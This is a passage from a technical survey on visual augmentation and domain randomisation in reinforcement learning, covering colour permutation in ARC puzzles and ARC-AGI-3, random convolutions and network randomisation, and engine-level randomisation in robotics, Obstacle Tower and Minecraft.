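A designer can also build the symmetry into the network so that it holds before any training. For a puzzle solver, the requirement is

f(σ(x)) = σ(f(x))

which means that recolouring the input x recolours the output in the same way and changes nothing else. One simple way to achieve this is to give each colour c its own number x_c and process all the colours with the same two weights:

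h_c = α · x_c + β · Σ_k x_k

Let x_c be the number of cells of colour c. The small grid has two colours, with counts of 4 and 1. With α = 2 and β = 1, the layer outputs 13 and 7. Swapping the colours changes the counts to 1 and 4 and the outputs to 7 and 13. The outputs swap too because no weight is specific to one colour.

A game policy needs one more step because it outputs an action, which has no colours to permute. If the last layers combine the results in a way that ignores their order, such as by adding them, then π(a | σ(o)) = π(a | o) for every permutation σ, including those that never appeared in training. Shuffled training only encourages this invariance, and 16! permutations are far too many to sample. However, a fully symmetric policy can never learn that a particular colour always means danger.

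Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* applies colour symmetry to ARC puzzles. Their system, CompressARC, trains a network from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and scores 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize reports a score of 21% with two guesses, about half of HRM's 41%.

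That comparison is weak evidence about symmetry, because HRM is hundreds of times larger and learns from many puzzles at once. mvakde's transformer, an ordinary network, allows a closer comparison. Its score fell from 44% to 20% when it trained on each puzzle separately, as CompressARC does. That is nearly the same score as the colour-symmetric CompressARC achieved under similar conditions. The two systems differ in many other ways, but their scores show no sign of a large advantage from building the symmetry in.

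### ARC-AGI-3

The third version of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), does consist of games, which are turn-based and use a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The agent has up to seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on a chosen cell. It receives no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that works as a tutorial, and later levels build on what the player has learned.

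The format suits palette permutation well. The designers avoid cultural conventions such as green for "go", so a new palette would not contradict anything a player knows from outside the game. But a colour can identify a mechanism within a game, so the permutation would have to stay the same through all of that game's levels. A new palette at level 2 could make what the player learned about colour in the tutorial misleading. Redrawing the palette within an episode causes the same problem on a shorter scale.

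According to *Memento 3* (2026), the benchmark scores efficiency on each level by dividing the human number of actions by the agent's, squaring the result and capping it at 1.15. An agent that needs 40 actions where people need 20 earns (20/40)² = 0.25. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that later levels count for more.

Large language models now lead, with ARC Prize's *Results* listing GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% in November 2026. Scores are lower under ARC Prize's standard set-up, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. For that set-up, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score, and 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100% with a "provider adapter", which preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next.

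Memory accounts for much of this difference. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6, tripled its score when it kept its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same change raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at its highest effort setting. GPT-6 Astra also wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact code. When it had access to a programming environment, it built maze solvers, board readers and other tools for individual games.

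Programs and written rules matter in the smaller systems too. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won the offline Kaggle competition, where each system had nine hours and a single graphics processor, with a score of 72.56%. At the competition's midpoint, its entry was a small language model that played by writing and running Python code, according to ARC Prize (2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The system tests guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files, without training any weights on the test games. In *Schema* (2026), an agent also discovers a game's rules by writing programs.

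None of these systems reports training on permuted colours, so there is no measured effect to compare with the ARC puzzle results. The strongest models may have little left to gain. GPT-6 Astra jumped to 98.6% with no change in how the games looked, so difficulty with the colours cannot have been its main obstacle. Smaller agents could be different. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, which concerns a system for the offline competition, claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs ARC-AGI-3.

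It is also unclear how much language models rely on familiar colour numbers. Lemes de Oliveira and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models could still solve some ARC puzzles after random words or symbols had replaced the colour numbers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes Gemini 3 Deep Think referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code. The usual palette was evidently in the model's training data. This does not show that the model's score depended on the palette, but running the same puzzles with permuted numbers would be an easy way to check.

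## Colour jitter, overlays and random convolutions

Channel permutation gives only six versions of a full-colour frame, and palette permutation works only if there is a palette. Researchers who want more variety usually recalculate the pixel values of the finished frame. This requires no access to the game's code, but most of these operations, unlike a permutation, can merge colours or hide objects.

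### Five ways to alter a finished frame

Colour jitter randomly changes the frame's overall colouring. Lee and colleagues' version draws brightness, contrast and saturation factors between 0.5 and 1.5 and keeps them for the whole episode. The brightness factor multiplies every pixel value. The contrast factor moves all pixels towards or away from the frame's average brightness, and the saturation factor moves each pixel towards or away from its own shade of grey.

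Because the factors are always positive, a pixel whose largest value is blue never becomes mainly red or green, though a blue sky may turn dark, pale or greyish. Jitter can also merge bright colours. A brightness factor of 1.5 turns red values of 180 and 200 into 270 and 300, and the program cuts both to the maximum of 255.

Lee and colleagues' colour jitter does not change hue. Kim, Ha and Kim (2025) use the same name in *Self-Predictive Dynamics for Generalization of Vision-based Reinforcement Learning* for an operation that also adds noise to hue, which can turn red into green. A result for "colour jitter" in one study may therefore not apply to another.

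Greyscale replaces a pixel's three values with a single shade. Lee and colleagues use the plain average, so (200, 50, 30) becomes 93 in every channel. (30, 50, 200) also becomes 93, so an agent could no longer tell a red door from a blue one in those colours. Inversion, which turns each value c into 255 − c, keeps every difference between colours but produces only one new version of each frame. Lee and colleagues apply it with a 50% chance.

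Coloured cutout paints rectangles over the picture. Cobbe and colleagues add several randomly coloured rectangles of varying sizes to every frame, while Lee and colleagues draw between zero and five per frame. Everything outside the rectangles stays the same, so an agent can often still recognise the background, but a badly placed rectangle may cover the next pit.

Random overlay blends the frame with an unrelated picture. Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced it with the formula

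altered frame = (1 − α) · frame + α · picture

They set α to 0.5 and took the photographs from Places, a collection of 1.8 million scenes. An α of 0.5 halves the contrast between any two objects in the game, and the photograph adds its own edges and shapes. A long platform will usually remain visible, but a small grey obstacle could be hard to find in a photograph of a forest.

The table shows the result of applying each operation to the reddish pixel (200, 50, 30). The overlay row uses a photograph whose pixel at the same position is (100, 150, 200).

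| Operation | Result | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter, brightness 0.5 | (100, 25, 15) | Shapes, textures, the dominant colour | Exact shades, some differences between bright colours |
| Greyscale | (93, 93, 93) | Shapes, most light and dark contrasts | Hue, differences between colours with equal averages |
| Inversion | (55, 205, 225) | Shapes, all differences between colours | The usual hues and the order of light and dark |
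| Coloured cutout | Unchanged or painted over | Everything outside the rectangles | Everything under them |
| Random overlay, α = 0.5 | (150, 100, 115) | Large shapes, at half contrast | Plain areas, faint details |

### Filters with random weights

Random convolution passes the frame through a small filter whose weights the program has just drawn at random. With a 3-by-3 filter, each output value is a weighted sum of 27 numbers, namely the red, green and blue values of a pixel and its eight neighbours:

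output_k = Σ_p Σ_c w(k, p, c) · input(p, c)

Here p indexes the nine positions, c the three input channels, and k the output channel. Three output channels need 81 weights in total, and the program uses the same 81 across the whole frame.

The effect on colour is easiest to follow with a 1-by-1 filter, which ignores the neighbours. Suppose the program draws these weights:

new red = 0.5 · red − 0.8 · green + 0.2 · blue
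new green = −0.3 · red + 0.6 · green + 0.9 · blue
new blue = 0.7 · red + 0.1 · green − 0.4 · blue

The reddish pixel (200, 50, 30) becomes (66, −3, 133), which is mostly blue, and the blue pixel (30, 50, 200) becomes (15, 201, −54), which is mostly green. A screen can't display the negative values, but a network can process them like any other numbers. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes such a filter as a random colour mapping. Channel permutations are special cases in which each row has one weight of 1 and two zeros.

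A 3-by-3 filter does much the same inside an area of one plain colour. All nine positions hold the same values, so the weights for each channel add up and the whole area becomes one new colour. At an edge, the filter covers both colours and produces new values in a strip about two pixels wide. Outlines therefore stay almost where they were, while patterns finer than the filter change. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that similar patches of a picture tend to give similar outputs, so the width of the filter sets the size of the smallest shape that survives.

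The random convolution's weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero, with variance 1/(3k²) for a filter of width k. For k = 3, the variance is 1/27 and each output is the sum of 27 products. The output's expected square therefore equals the average square of the 27 inputs, which keeps the altered frame in roughly the same numerical range as the original.

### Network randomisation

In 2019, Lee and colleagues built a full training method around these filters, known as network randomisation because the filter acts as an extra first layer of the network. This layer never learns. Each training iteration goes as follows:

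1. The program draws a fresh 3-by-3 filter. With probability 0.1, it instead uses a filter that leaves frames unchanged.
2. The agent plays 32 copies of the game for 256 steps each, choosing its actions from the filtered frames.
3. PPO updates the policy on the same 8,192 filtered frames.
4. The program discards the filter.

Over 100 million timesteps, the agent trains with about 12,200 filters, of which about 1,220 leave the picture unchanged. Lee and colleagues kept these clean frames because training only on altered frames can make learning harder. Of the fractions of clean frames they tried in their larger CoinRun test, 0.1 gave the best results on unseen levels.

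An attempt at a CoinRun level can last more than 256 steps, so the colours sometimes change partway through. This matters less than it would for an agent that tracks objects across frames, because the policy acts on a single frame, and two squares painted in the corner show the agent's speed. But the filter also recolours those squares, so a given speed no longer has a fixed colour.

The method also adds a feature-matching loss, which penalises the network for responding differently to the clean and filtered versions of a frame:

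L_FM = average of ‖h(f(s; φ); θ) − h(s; θ)‖²

In this formula, s is the clean frame, f(s; φ) is the frame after a filter with weights φ, and h is the output of the policy network's second-to-last layer, which depends on the learned weights θ. If that layer had only two outputs, (2, 5) for the clean frame and (3, 3) for the filtered one, the loss would be 1² + 2² = 5. The total loss is

L = L_policy + 0.002 · L_FM

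so this frame would add 0.01. On its own, the matching loss would be zero for a network that gave the same output for every frame. Such a network could not play the game, and the policy loss works against it.

During testing, the agent passes each frame through ten random filters and averages the resulting action probabilities. It could do the same with the six channel orders. Averaging raised the success rate and made it less variable, but using more than about ten filters added little. However, the agent has to run its network ten times per step.

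Lee and colleagues also tried placing the random layer deeper in the network. The deeper they placed it, the worse the agent did on unseen levels, so they left it at the input.

### One CoinRun level with new backgrounds

In their small test, Lee and colleagues trained agents for 100 million timesteps on one CoinRun level with two moving obstacles and a blue desert in the background. They then swapped in 26 other backgrounds, including a seabed and several views of space, while keeping the layout fixed. The table gives the average success rate over three runs, with the standard deviation between runs for the new backgrounds.

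| Training method | Training background | New backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100% | 34.6% ± 4.5 |
| Greyscale | 100% | 26.9% ± 13.1 |
| Inversion | 95.0% | 37.5% ± 0.8 |
| Coloured cutout | 100% | 41.9% ± 5.5 |
| Colour jitter | 100% | 43.1% ± 1.4 |
| Random filter alone | 95.0% | 76.7% ± 1.3 |
| Random filter and feature matching | 100% | 78.1% ± 3.5 |

Three runs are too few to rank the weaker methods. Greyscale's results varied so much that its low average may be due to chance. But the full method beats jitter by 35 points, about ten times the larger of the two standard deviations, so that gap is very unlikely to be chance. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the filter, since feature matching adds 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs.

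The standard deviations come only from repeated training runs on the same level with the same blue desert background, so they do not measure how much the results would change with another layout or training background.

Lee and colleagues also checked whether the network produces similar features for matching moments in different scenery. They took a frame from one recorded playthrough, found the frame with the most similar features in a second playthrough, and then looked for that frame's closest match in the first. If this match was within one step of the starting frame, they counted the starting frame as consistent. This happened for 18.9% of frames with plain PPO, 32.2% with jitter and 67.8% with the full method. The test is useful because it does not depend on whether the agent finishes the level.

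### New layouts in new scenery

In the larger CoinRun test, the layouts and all the themes were new. The ground was dirt, grass or a planet's surface on the 500 training levels, but sand, snow or stone on the 1,000 test levels. The character changed from beige or blue to green, pink or yellow, and the backgrounds and moving obstacles were also new. Only the rules and the program that arranges the levels stayed the same.

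The full method succeeded on 58.7% of the test levels, compared with 39.8% for coloured cutout, again averaged over three runs. Neither technique gives the agent new layouts to practise on, so most of the 18.9-point difference probably comes from better handling of unfamiliar scenery.

The same method succeeded 99.6% of the time on its training levels, so its generalisation gap was about 41 percentage points when both the scenery and the layouts were new.

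Two other tests changed only the appearance. In a 3D maze game from DeepMind Lab, agents earned ten points for each object they collected within 90 seconds. With new walls and floors, plain PPO averaged 55.4 points and the full method 358.2, or roughly 6 objects against 36. In a simulated task where a robot arm lifts a block, plain PPO scored 59.2 and the full method 356.8. Plain PPO again trained with one fixed appearance, so the gaps reflect both how fragile such an agent is and how much the filters help.

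### Bright dogs and dark cats

Lee and colleagues also tested the filters on an image classifier whose training data contained a misleading cue. Every dog in the training photographs was bright and every cat was dark, while the test photographs showed dark dogs and bright cats. An ordinary network classified only 40.3% of the test images correctly, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must often have been classifying the animals by their colouring.

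Random filters with feature matching raised this to 84.4%. Greyscale reached 70.9%, inversion 47.1%, jitter 43.5% and cutout 41.2%. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier method that reached 90.3%, but it used information about which animals were bright and started from a network already trained on other photographs.

The greyscale result is odd, because a bright dog is still bright in black and white. Perhaps the classifier relied on hue as much as on brightness. Greyscale was the weakest of the simple operations in the one-level CoinRun test, so how well an operation handles one misleading cue is a poor guide to how well it handles another.

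The researchers chose the training settings using a validation set that also had dark dogs and bright cats. All the methods had this help, so the comparison is fair, but the scores may be somewhat higher than if nobody had known how the test images would differ.

### Why the random filters did better than jitter

Colour jitter produces a much narrower range of appearances than random convolution. Jitter varies three numbers around the original look and never changes the dominant colour, so a blue desert stays blue and never looks much like a seabed or a field of stars. A random filter has 81 weights centred on zero, so any filter is as likely as its exact negative. Areas darker than their surroundings therefore come out brighter about half the time, and hues change freely.

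Inversion also reverses light and dark but helped little in either test, so reversal is not enough by itself. Inversion gives each picture only two versions, and a network could learn both, much as an agent could learn all six channel orders. Learning 12,200 separate recolourings would be far harder than learning to use the outlines they share.

The filters also change fine texture, which jitter leaves alone. Lee and colleagues did not measure how much this contributes, but Xu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits give some idea. They trained a small network on 10,000 images from one collection and tested it on four others, with five runs per method. Average accuracy was 53.5% with no alteration, 55.0% with greyscale, 57.0% with jitter and 72.0% with random filters one to seven pixels wide. Filters of 1 by 1, which change colour but not texture, reached 69.2% when applied to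 only a tenth of the training images.

In this test, most of the benefit came from recolouring, and jitter's weakness was probably the narrow range of colours it produced. A fixed edge-detecting filter with no randomness also beat jitter, scoring 63.6%. This suggests that attention to outlines helps too. However, these were white digits on black, and a game level has far more texture to overfit.

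Xu and colleagues found more direct evidence about shape in networks trained on ordinary photographs. They used a standard measure of how often a classifier goes by an object's shape when shape and texture suggest different answers. Random filters raised this rate from 25% to 48%, and blending the filtered picture with the original raised it to 55%.

Relying on shape reduces accuracy where texture is informative. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues trained on three styles of picture and tested on a fourth. A version of their method that also penalised inconsistent predictions raised accuracy on sketches from 55.3% to 71.7%, but lowered it on photographs from 86.8% to 81.2%.

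*Progressive Random Convolutions for Single Domain Generalization* (2023) warns that large filters distort the meaning of a picture and can stop being useful. In a frame of 64 by 64 pixels, a filter seven pixels wide could blur a bullet or a narrow gap beyond recognition. Even a small filter prevents the agent from relying on a particular colour, although Lee and colleagues' agents could still collect gold coins and avoid silver ones when the coins' positions showed which were which.

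### Later uses of filters and overlays

Network randomisation does not always help on unseen levels. In *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) tested it on all 16 Procgen games, with ten runs per game, and scaled the scores so that plain PPO had 100 in every game. Agents trained with network randomisation averaged 78.0 on held-out levels and 87.6 on training levels, worse than plain PPO on both. Held-out Procgen levels use the same pool of artwork as the training levels, so the filters had less unfamiliar scenery to help with than in Lee and colleagues' tests.

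Random convolution and colour jitter were still useful as candidates when choosing a transformation for each game. Raileanu and colleagues, who used a different training method, found that jitter was the best of eight transformations in Climber, Miner and Ninja, and that random convolution was the best in Jumper. *A Comprehensive Survey of Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that Climber's backgrounds vary a lot between levels, which may explain why changing colours helped there. This kind of explanation has limits, because Ninja and Jumper look rather alike, yet different transformations worked best in each.

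Much of the later work uses simulated robots instead of games. Hansen and Wang classed random convolution as a "strong" alteration, which improves generalisation but slows learning. They therefore trained the policy on frames with their original colours and used filtered or blended frames only to train the encoder. Kim and colleagues picked one of four alterations at random (greyscale, random convolution, jitter or coloured cutout) and reported that the mixture worked better than any single one. *Dream to Generalize* (2025) uses overlays as its stronger alteration, alongside small random shifts.

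Overlays and random convolutions prepare an agent for different kinds of change. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares them on five control tasks in which a perfect score is 1,000. When the test changed the colours, Hansen and Wang's method averaged 848 with random convolution and 826 with overlays. When the test put a video in the background, it averaged 583 with convolution and 810 with overlays. A later method showed the same pattern, averaging 895 with convolution and 889 with overlays when the colours changed, and 687 with convolution and 848 with overlays when the background was a video.

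Random convolution is only very slightly better than overlays on colours, while overlays are much better on video. This is expected, because a filter can recolour a plain background but cannot fill it with new objects as an overlaid photograph can. The colour results for the three tasks that both papers list are identical to those in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation* (2021), so they are not new evidence.

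Wang and colleagues deal with the problem by randomly choosing one of the two operations for each batch of frames. On a finger-spinning task with the hardest video backgrounds, their own agent scored 227 with convolution alone, 464 with overlays alone and 833 with both. The combination also scored highest on the two other tasks in this comparison, over five runs each.

Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, take a rather different view. Their agent learns to predict the consequences of its actions and plans with those predictions. It generalised well with overlays, its default, and nearly as well with random convolution, and they conclude that the choice of alteration does not drive its robustness. Their headline scores pool seven kinds of visual change, which could hide the differences that Wang and colleagues found.

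The share of altered frames also mattered. Park and colleagues normally alter half the frames in each batch. When they instead put an overlay on every frame and dropped their usual small random shifts, the score under unfamiliar visuals fell to 48% of the full method's on two control tasks. Shifts without overlays scored 83%. On two robot-arm tasks, overlays on every frame did better than shifts alone, at 62% against 47%. Lee and colleagues' best setting, in which only a tenth of the filters left frames clean, may therefore not suit other agents or tasks.

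A newer kind of overlay keeps more of the original image in the areas that matter to the task. *Attention from Action, for Action* (2026), a paper on robot policies, describes an ordinary overlay that keeps 60% of the original everywhere and a guided one that varies this share from pixel to pixel. A separate network estimates which areas matter, and the guided overlay keeps up to 80% of the original there and as little as 30% elsewhere. It keeps some of the original everywhere because the estimate can be wrong, and completely replacing the areas judged unimportant can make the policy worse.

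## Domain randomisation: changing the look inside the game engine

A guided overlay needs a second network to estimate which parts of a frame matter. Changing the look inside the game engine, the program that draws the frames, needs no estimate because the ground, the coin and the sky are separate objects there. An experimenter with access to the engine can give the ground a new texture in every episode and leave the coin gold. This is a visual form of domain randomisation, which means training across many randomly varied versions of a simulator. If the versions vary enough, a case that was not in the training data should look to the network like another version.

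### Real robots and random textures

Domain randomisation comes from robotics, where the unseen setting is the real world. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can break it, so researchers train in simulators, whose images differ from a real camera's. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) traces the idea to 1995, before deep learning, when researchers added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning. Newer methods change the simulator's settings directly.

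Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, trained a small drone to avoid collisions without using real photographs. Their simulator had nine training hallways and randomly varied the furniture, lights and wall textures, which included wood, carpet and glass. From one camera image, the network chose among 1,681 flight directions. In two university buildings, the real drone flew 219 metres and collided 10 times. A controller with a simpler training method collided 20 times over 216 metres. The training carried over to real corridors, but both controllers had learned from randomised images, so the flights don't show how much the randomisation contributed.

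Sadeghi and Levine tested that separately, without flying. They trained networks to mark the free space in a picture and compared them on 620 real images. Training with random textures and lighting gave better results than training with fixed ones in the same nine hallways. It also gave better results than training in a realistic reconstruction of a hallway in one of the buildings where the test images were taken.

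In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate an object on a table. For every training image, their simulator chose new textures for the objects, table, floor, background and robot. Each texture was a plain random colour, a gradient between two colours or a checker pattern. The simulator also varied the lights and the camera, and added up to ten other objects as distractions. On 480 real webcam images, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. A robot using the network's estimates picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

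With 10,000 training images, accuracy dropped sharply when the images used fewer than 1,000 different combinations of textures and lighting. Leaving the distracting objects out of training raised the average error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres.

Tobin and colleagues gave the network the correct position for every training image, whereas a game-playing agent has to learn from rewards. Their result shows that a network trained with random textures can learn to find objects by shape, but not that an agent can do so while also learning to play.

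### The objective and the procedure

Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average score:

maximise over π: E_{ξ∼P} [ J(π, ξ) ]

Here ξ is one complete appearance setting, such as a list of colours, textures and light positions. P is the distribution the experimenter draws settings from, J(π, ξ) is the expected score of policy π under setting ξ, and E is the average over draws.

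A policy can have a high average score and still fail on one background. Suppose there are ten equally likely backgrounds. One policy scores 10 on nine of them and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 9. Another scores 8 on all ten. Because the objective is the average score, it favours the first policy.

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which parameters to vary. *InternData-A1* (2025), which generates training data for robots, varies the strength and direction of the light, the camera, the room and the objects. It replaces an object only with another of the same category.
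2. Set a range for each parameter. In the same system, the camera can turn by up to 5 degrees and move by up to 5 centimetres.
3. Draw one setting at the start of each episode and keep it until the end, as with colour shuffling.
4. Widen the ranges once the agent plays well.

Many projects skip the last step and keep the ranges fixed.

### Widening the ranges automatically

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI automated the widening of the randomisation ranges in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019). A standard solver worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. One network estimated the cube's position and orientation from three cameras. A separate policy, trained with PPO, chose the finger movements from such estimates, not pixels.

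Automatic domain randomisation starts with a single version of the simulator. Each parameter has a lower and an upper limit, and the program usually draws a value evenly from between them. Occasionally, it sets one randomly chosen parameter to one of its limits, draws the others as usual and tests the network. After enough tests at that limit, it averages the results and moves the limit outward by a fixed step if the average is above a high threshold, or inward if it is below a low one.

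Suppose a lamp's brightness currently ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and the step is 0.1. If the network does well with the lamp at 1.2, the range widens to 0.8 to 1.3. If it does badly, the range shrinks to 0.8 to 1.1. The experimenter still has to choose the parameters, the thresholds and the step.

For the vision network, having some randomisation mattered far more than automating it. Without randomisation, the average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With ranges set by hand, it was 7 degrees in simulation and 8 on real images. Widening the ranges automatically reduced the error on real images only from 7.8 to 7.5 degrees, in about the same training time.

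The gains were much larger for the control policy, where the parameters were mostly physical, such as friction and gravity. In a simpler task, the hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another, up to 50 times. On the real hand, a policy trained with manually set ranges averaged 2.7 turns before failing, and one trained for the same time with automatic widening averaged 13.3. With the cube, the best policy completed a full 43-step scramble, which is as hard as solving it, in 2 of 10 trials. It had trained for months and used sensors inside the cube to measure the face angles. When the cameras had to measure those angles as well, it completed the scramble in none of 10 trials.

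Akkaya and colleagues also tested whether a policy could train on the final ranges from the start, without gradual widening. In simulation, policies took longer to train on wider fixed ranges, and the policy whose ranges widened gradually learned fastest. This test used the block task, so it is only indirect evidence about colours and textures.

### Engine changes and frame changes compared

| | Change inside the engine | Change to the finished frame |
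|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The game's code or settings | Only the frames |
| What can vary | Each object's colour, texture or model, the lights, the camera | Pixel values |
| The goal's colour | Can stay fixed while the scenery changes | Usually changes with everything else |
| One moment in two looks | The engine must draw the same state twice | The program alters a copy of the frame |

The main advantage of randomising inside the engine is that the experimenter can choose which objects change. If red doors are locked and blue doors are open, the experimenter can randomise the walls and leave the doors alone. A random filter recolours the doors as well, and if the filter changes between episodes, red no longer means locked. The engine can also reject any random colour scheme that would make the game unplayable, such as one that makes a pit the same colour as the ground around it.

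A frame transformation cannot move a lamp so that shadows fall elsewhere, or show a side of an object that the camera did not capture. This may not matter much for a flat game with simple artwork, but in a 3D game a frame transformation can only roughly imitate changes in lighting and viewpoint.

Some projects combine changes inside the engine with changes to the finished images. *GS-Playground* (2026), a robot simulator, moves the cameras inside the engine by up to 2 centimetres along each axis and turns them by up to 5 degrees. Its scenes have fixed lighting built in, so it changes brightness, contrast and exposure on the finished images. *ReShoot* (2026) instead uses a generative model to redraw recorded robot demonstrations. On average, half of each training batch is still original recordings, because the generated frames only approximate the setting in which the policy will be tested.

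### Randomising colours and randomising physics

Slaoui, Clements and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning*, separate visual from physical randomisation because the two have different aims. Visual randomisation should teach the agent to ignore changes such as a new colour for a pit, while physical randomisation should teach it to adjust to changes such as a change in gravity, which may require it to jump earlier.

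Adjusting usually requires memory, since one frame rarely shows how strong gravity is. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) reports that policies with memory coped with more physical variation in training and did better on a real robot. The Rubik's cube policy also had memory. In simulation, its first turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which took about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased its memory, the next turn again took longer.

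Chen, Hu and colleagues worked out when training with domain randomisation should transfer to the real world in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021). They assume that training finds the policy with the best average score over M equally likely versions of the simulator, and that the real world is one of those versions. They define the policy's loss in a version as the best possible score in that version minus the policy's score.

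One of their results has a short proof. Suppose some policy loses at most C points in every version. Its average loss is then at most C, and the best-average policy's average loss can't be higher. Losses are never negative, so the best-average policy's losses over all M versions add up to at most MC, and none of them can exceed that total:

loss in the real version ≤ M · C

The theory concerns physical parameters, but the same arithmetic applies to colours. In the game with four levels and a fork, a policy that finds the pit loses nothing against any background, so C is 0. The best-average policy must therefore be perfect against every background in the training range. Since the objective doesn't force a compromise, if an agent trained with visual randomisation still fails inside its range, the cause is imperfect learning, a network that cannot represent the right policy, or a picture that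 hides something important.

With physics, it often does. If gravity varies and the agent has no memory, it may have to settle for a cautious jump that works tolerably under every gravity. No policy without memory is then close to the best in every version, so C is large. Chen and colleagues show that with memory, the loss over an episode of H steps grows roughly as √H in the general case, so the bound for an episode 100 times longer is only about 10 times higher, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Without memory, the loss grows in proportion to H in the worst case.

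This guarantee assumes that the agent can always get from one state to another within a limited time. It does not apply directly to a platform game where falling into a pit ends the attempt, because the agent can't recover from a fatal first jump and so can't use that jump to learn how strong gravity is.

For parameters that vary continuously, such as colour, the chance of drawing exactly the real setting is zero. Chen and colleagues therefore use the probability ν of drawing a setting within a small distance ε of it:

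loss in the real version ≤ C / ν + L · ε

L limits how fast the policy's score changes between nearby settings. If no draw lands near the target, ν is zero and the bound is useless. If the range is very wide, ν is small and the first term can be large. With colours, though, C may be zero, and then a small ν does no harm in theory. The theory leaves out how long it takes to find the policy with the best average score, and wide colour ranges lengthen that search in practice.

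### Obstacle Tower and its visual themes

*Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) brought engine-level variation into a 3D game benchmark. The agent climbs a tower of increasingly difficult floors, avoiding enemies and pits and finding keys for locked doors. A program generates the rooms and floor plans. It also chooses the direction, strength and colour of the light and one of five visual themes: Ancient, Moorish, Industrial, Modern or Future. A theme sets the shapes of the 3D models as well as their textures, so it changes more than colour.

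The benchmark tests agents on new towers, once with familiar themes and once with an unseen theme. Juliani and colleagues trained agents on 100 towers in the Ancient and Moorish themes. Agents using Rainbow, an algorithm that estimates future rewards, completed an average of 3.4 floors with the familiar themes but only 0.8 with the unseen Industrial theme. PPO agents completed 0.8 and 0.6 floors on the two tests, too few to show much about either. People also did worse with the unseen theme, averaging 9.3 floors compared with 15.6, so the theme itself may have been somewhat harder, though only 15 people took part in the whole study.

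Unity, the game-engine company behind the benchmark, then ran a public challenge and received close to 3,000 agents. Alex Nichol won with an average of 19.4 floors, about the level of experienced human players. His agent used human demonstrations and a separate network that recognised objects such as doors and boxes. The challenge tested agents on five new towers but left out unseen themes, because Unity's own agents had "performed catastrophically" on them. The result is therefore good evidence about new layouts but little evidence about new appearances.

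Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues ran the missing test in *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), using the method that had placed them seventh. In three training runs, they trained PPO agents on 100 towers, limited to ten floors, and randomly alternated the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes. They then tested the agents on five new towers in all five themes.

| Test | Average floor reached |
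|---|---|
| Training towers, training themes | about 8.7 |
| New towers, training themes | about 6 |
| New towers, unseen themes | about 1 |

The agents climbed nearly three fewer floors in the new towers, and another five fewer with the new themes. The themes were tested on the same five towers, so layout differences can't explain the second drop. Differently shaped objects may explain some of it.

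These agents did train with visual randomisation, but with only three themes and changes in lighting. Even across those themes, their performance varied. On one puzzle that required two precise jumps to reach a key, they succeeded 33% of the time in the Modern theme, 30% in the Industrial theme and never in the Ancient theme, a difference that an average over the three themes would have hidden. Pleines and colleagues suggest that the key may be hard to see against the Ancient theme's brown surroundings.

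Training with wide randomisation also takes a long time in Obstacle Tower because the game runs slowly. On the same computer, CoinRun ran at 5,375 steps per second and the ten-floor Obstacle Tower at 51, so an agent takes about 100 times as long to see the same number of frames.

### Re-textured Minecraft

The MineRL competitions applied engine-level visual changes to human demonstrations as well as to the game. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and Hofmann, 2019) describes a contest to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. Entrants received over 60 million recorded pairs of game states and human actions. Because the recordings store the game's state, the organisers could replay them with different graphics.

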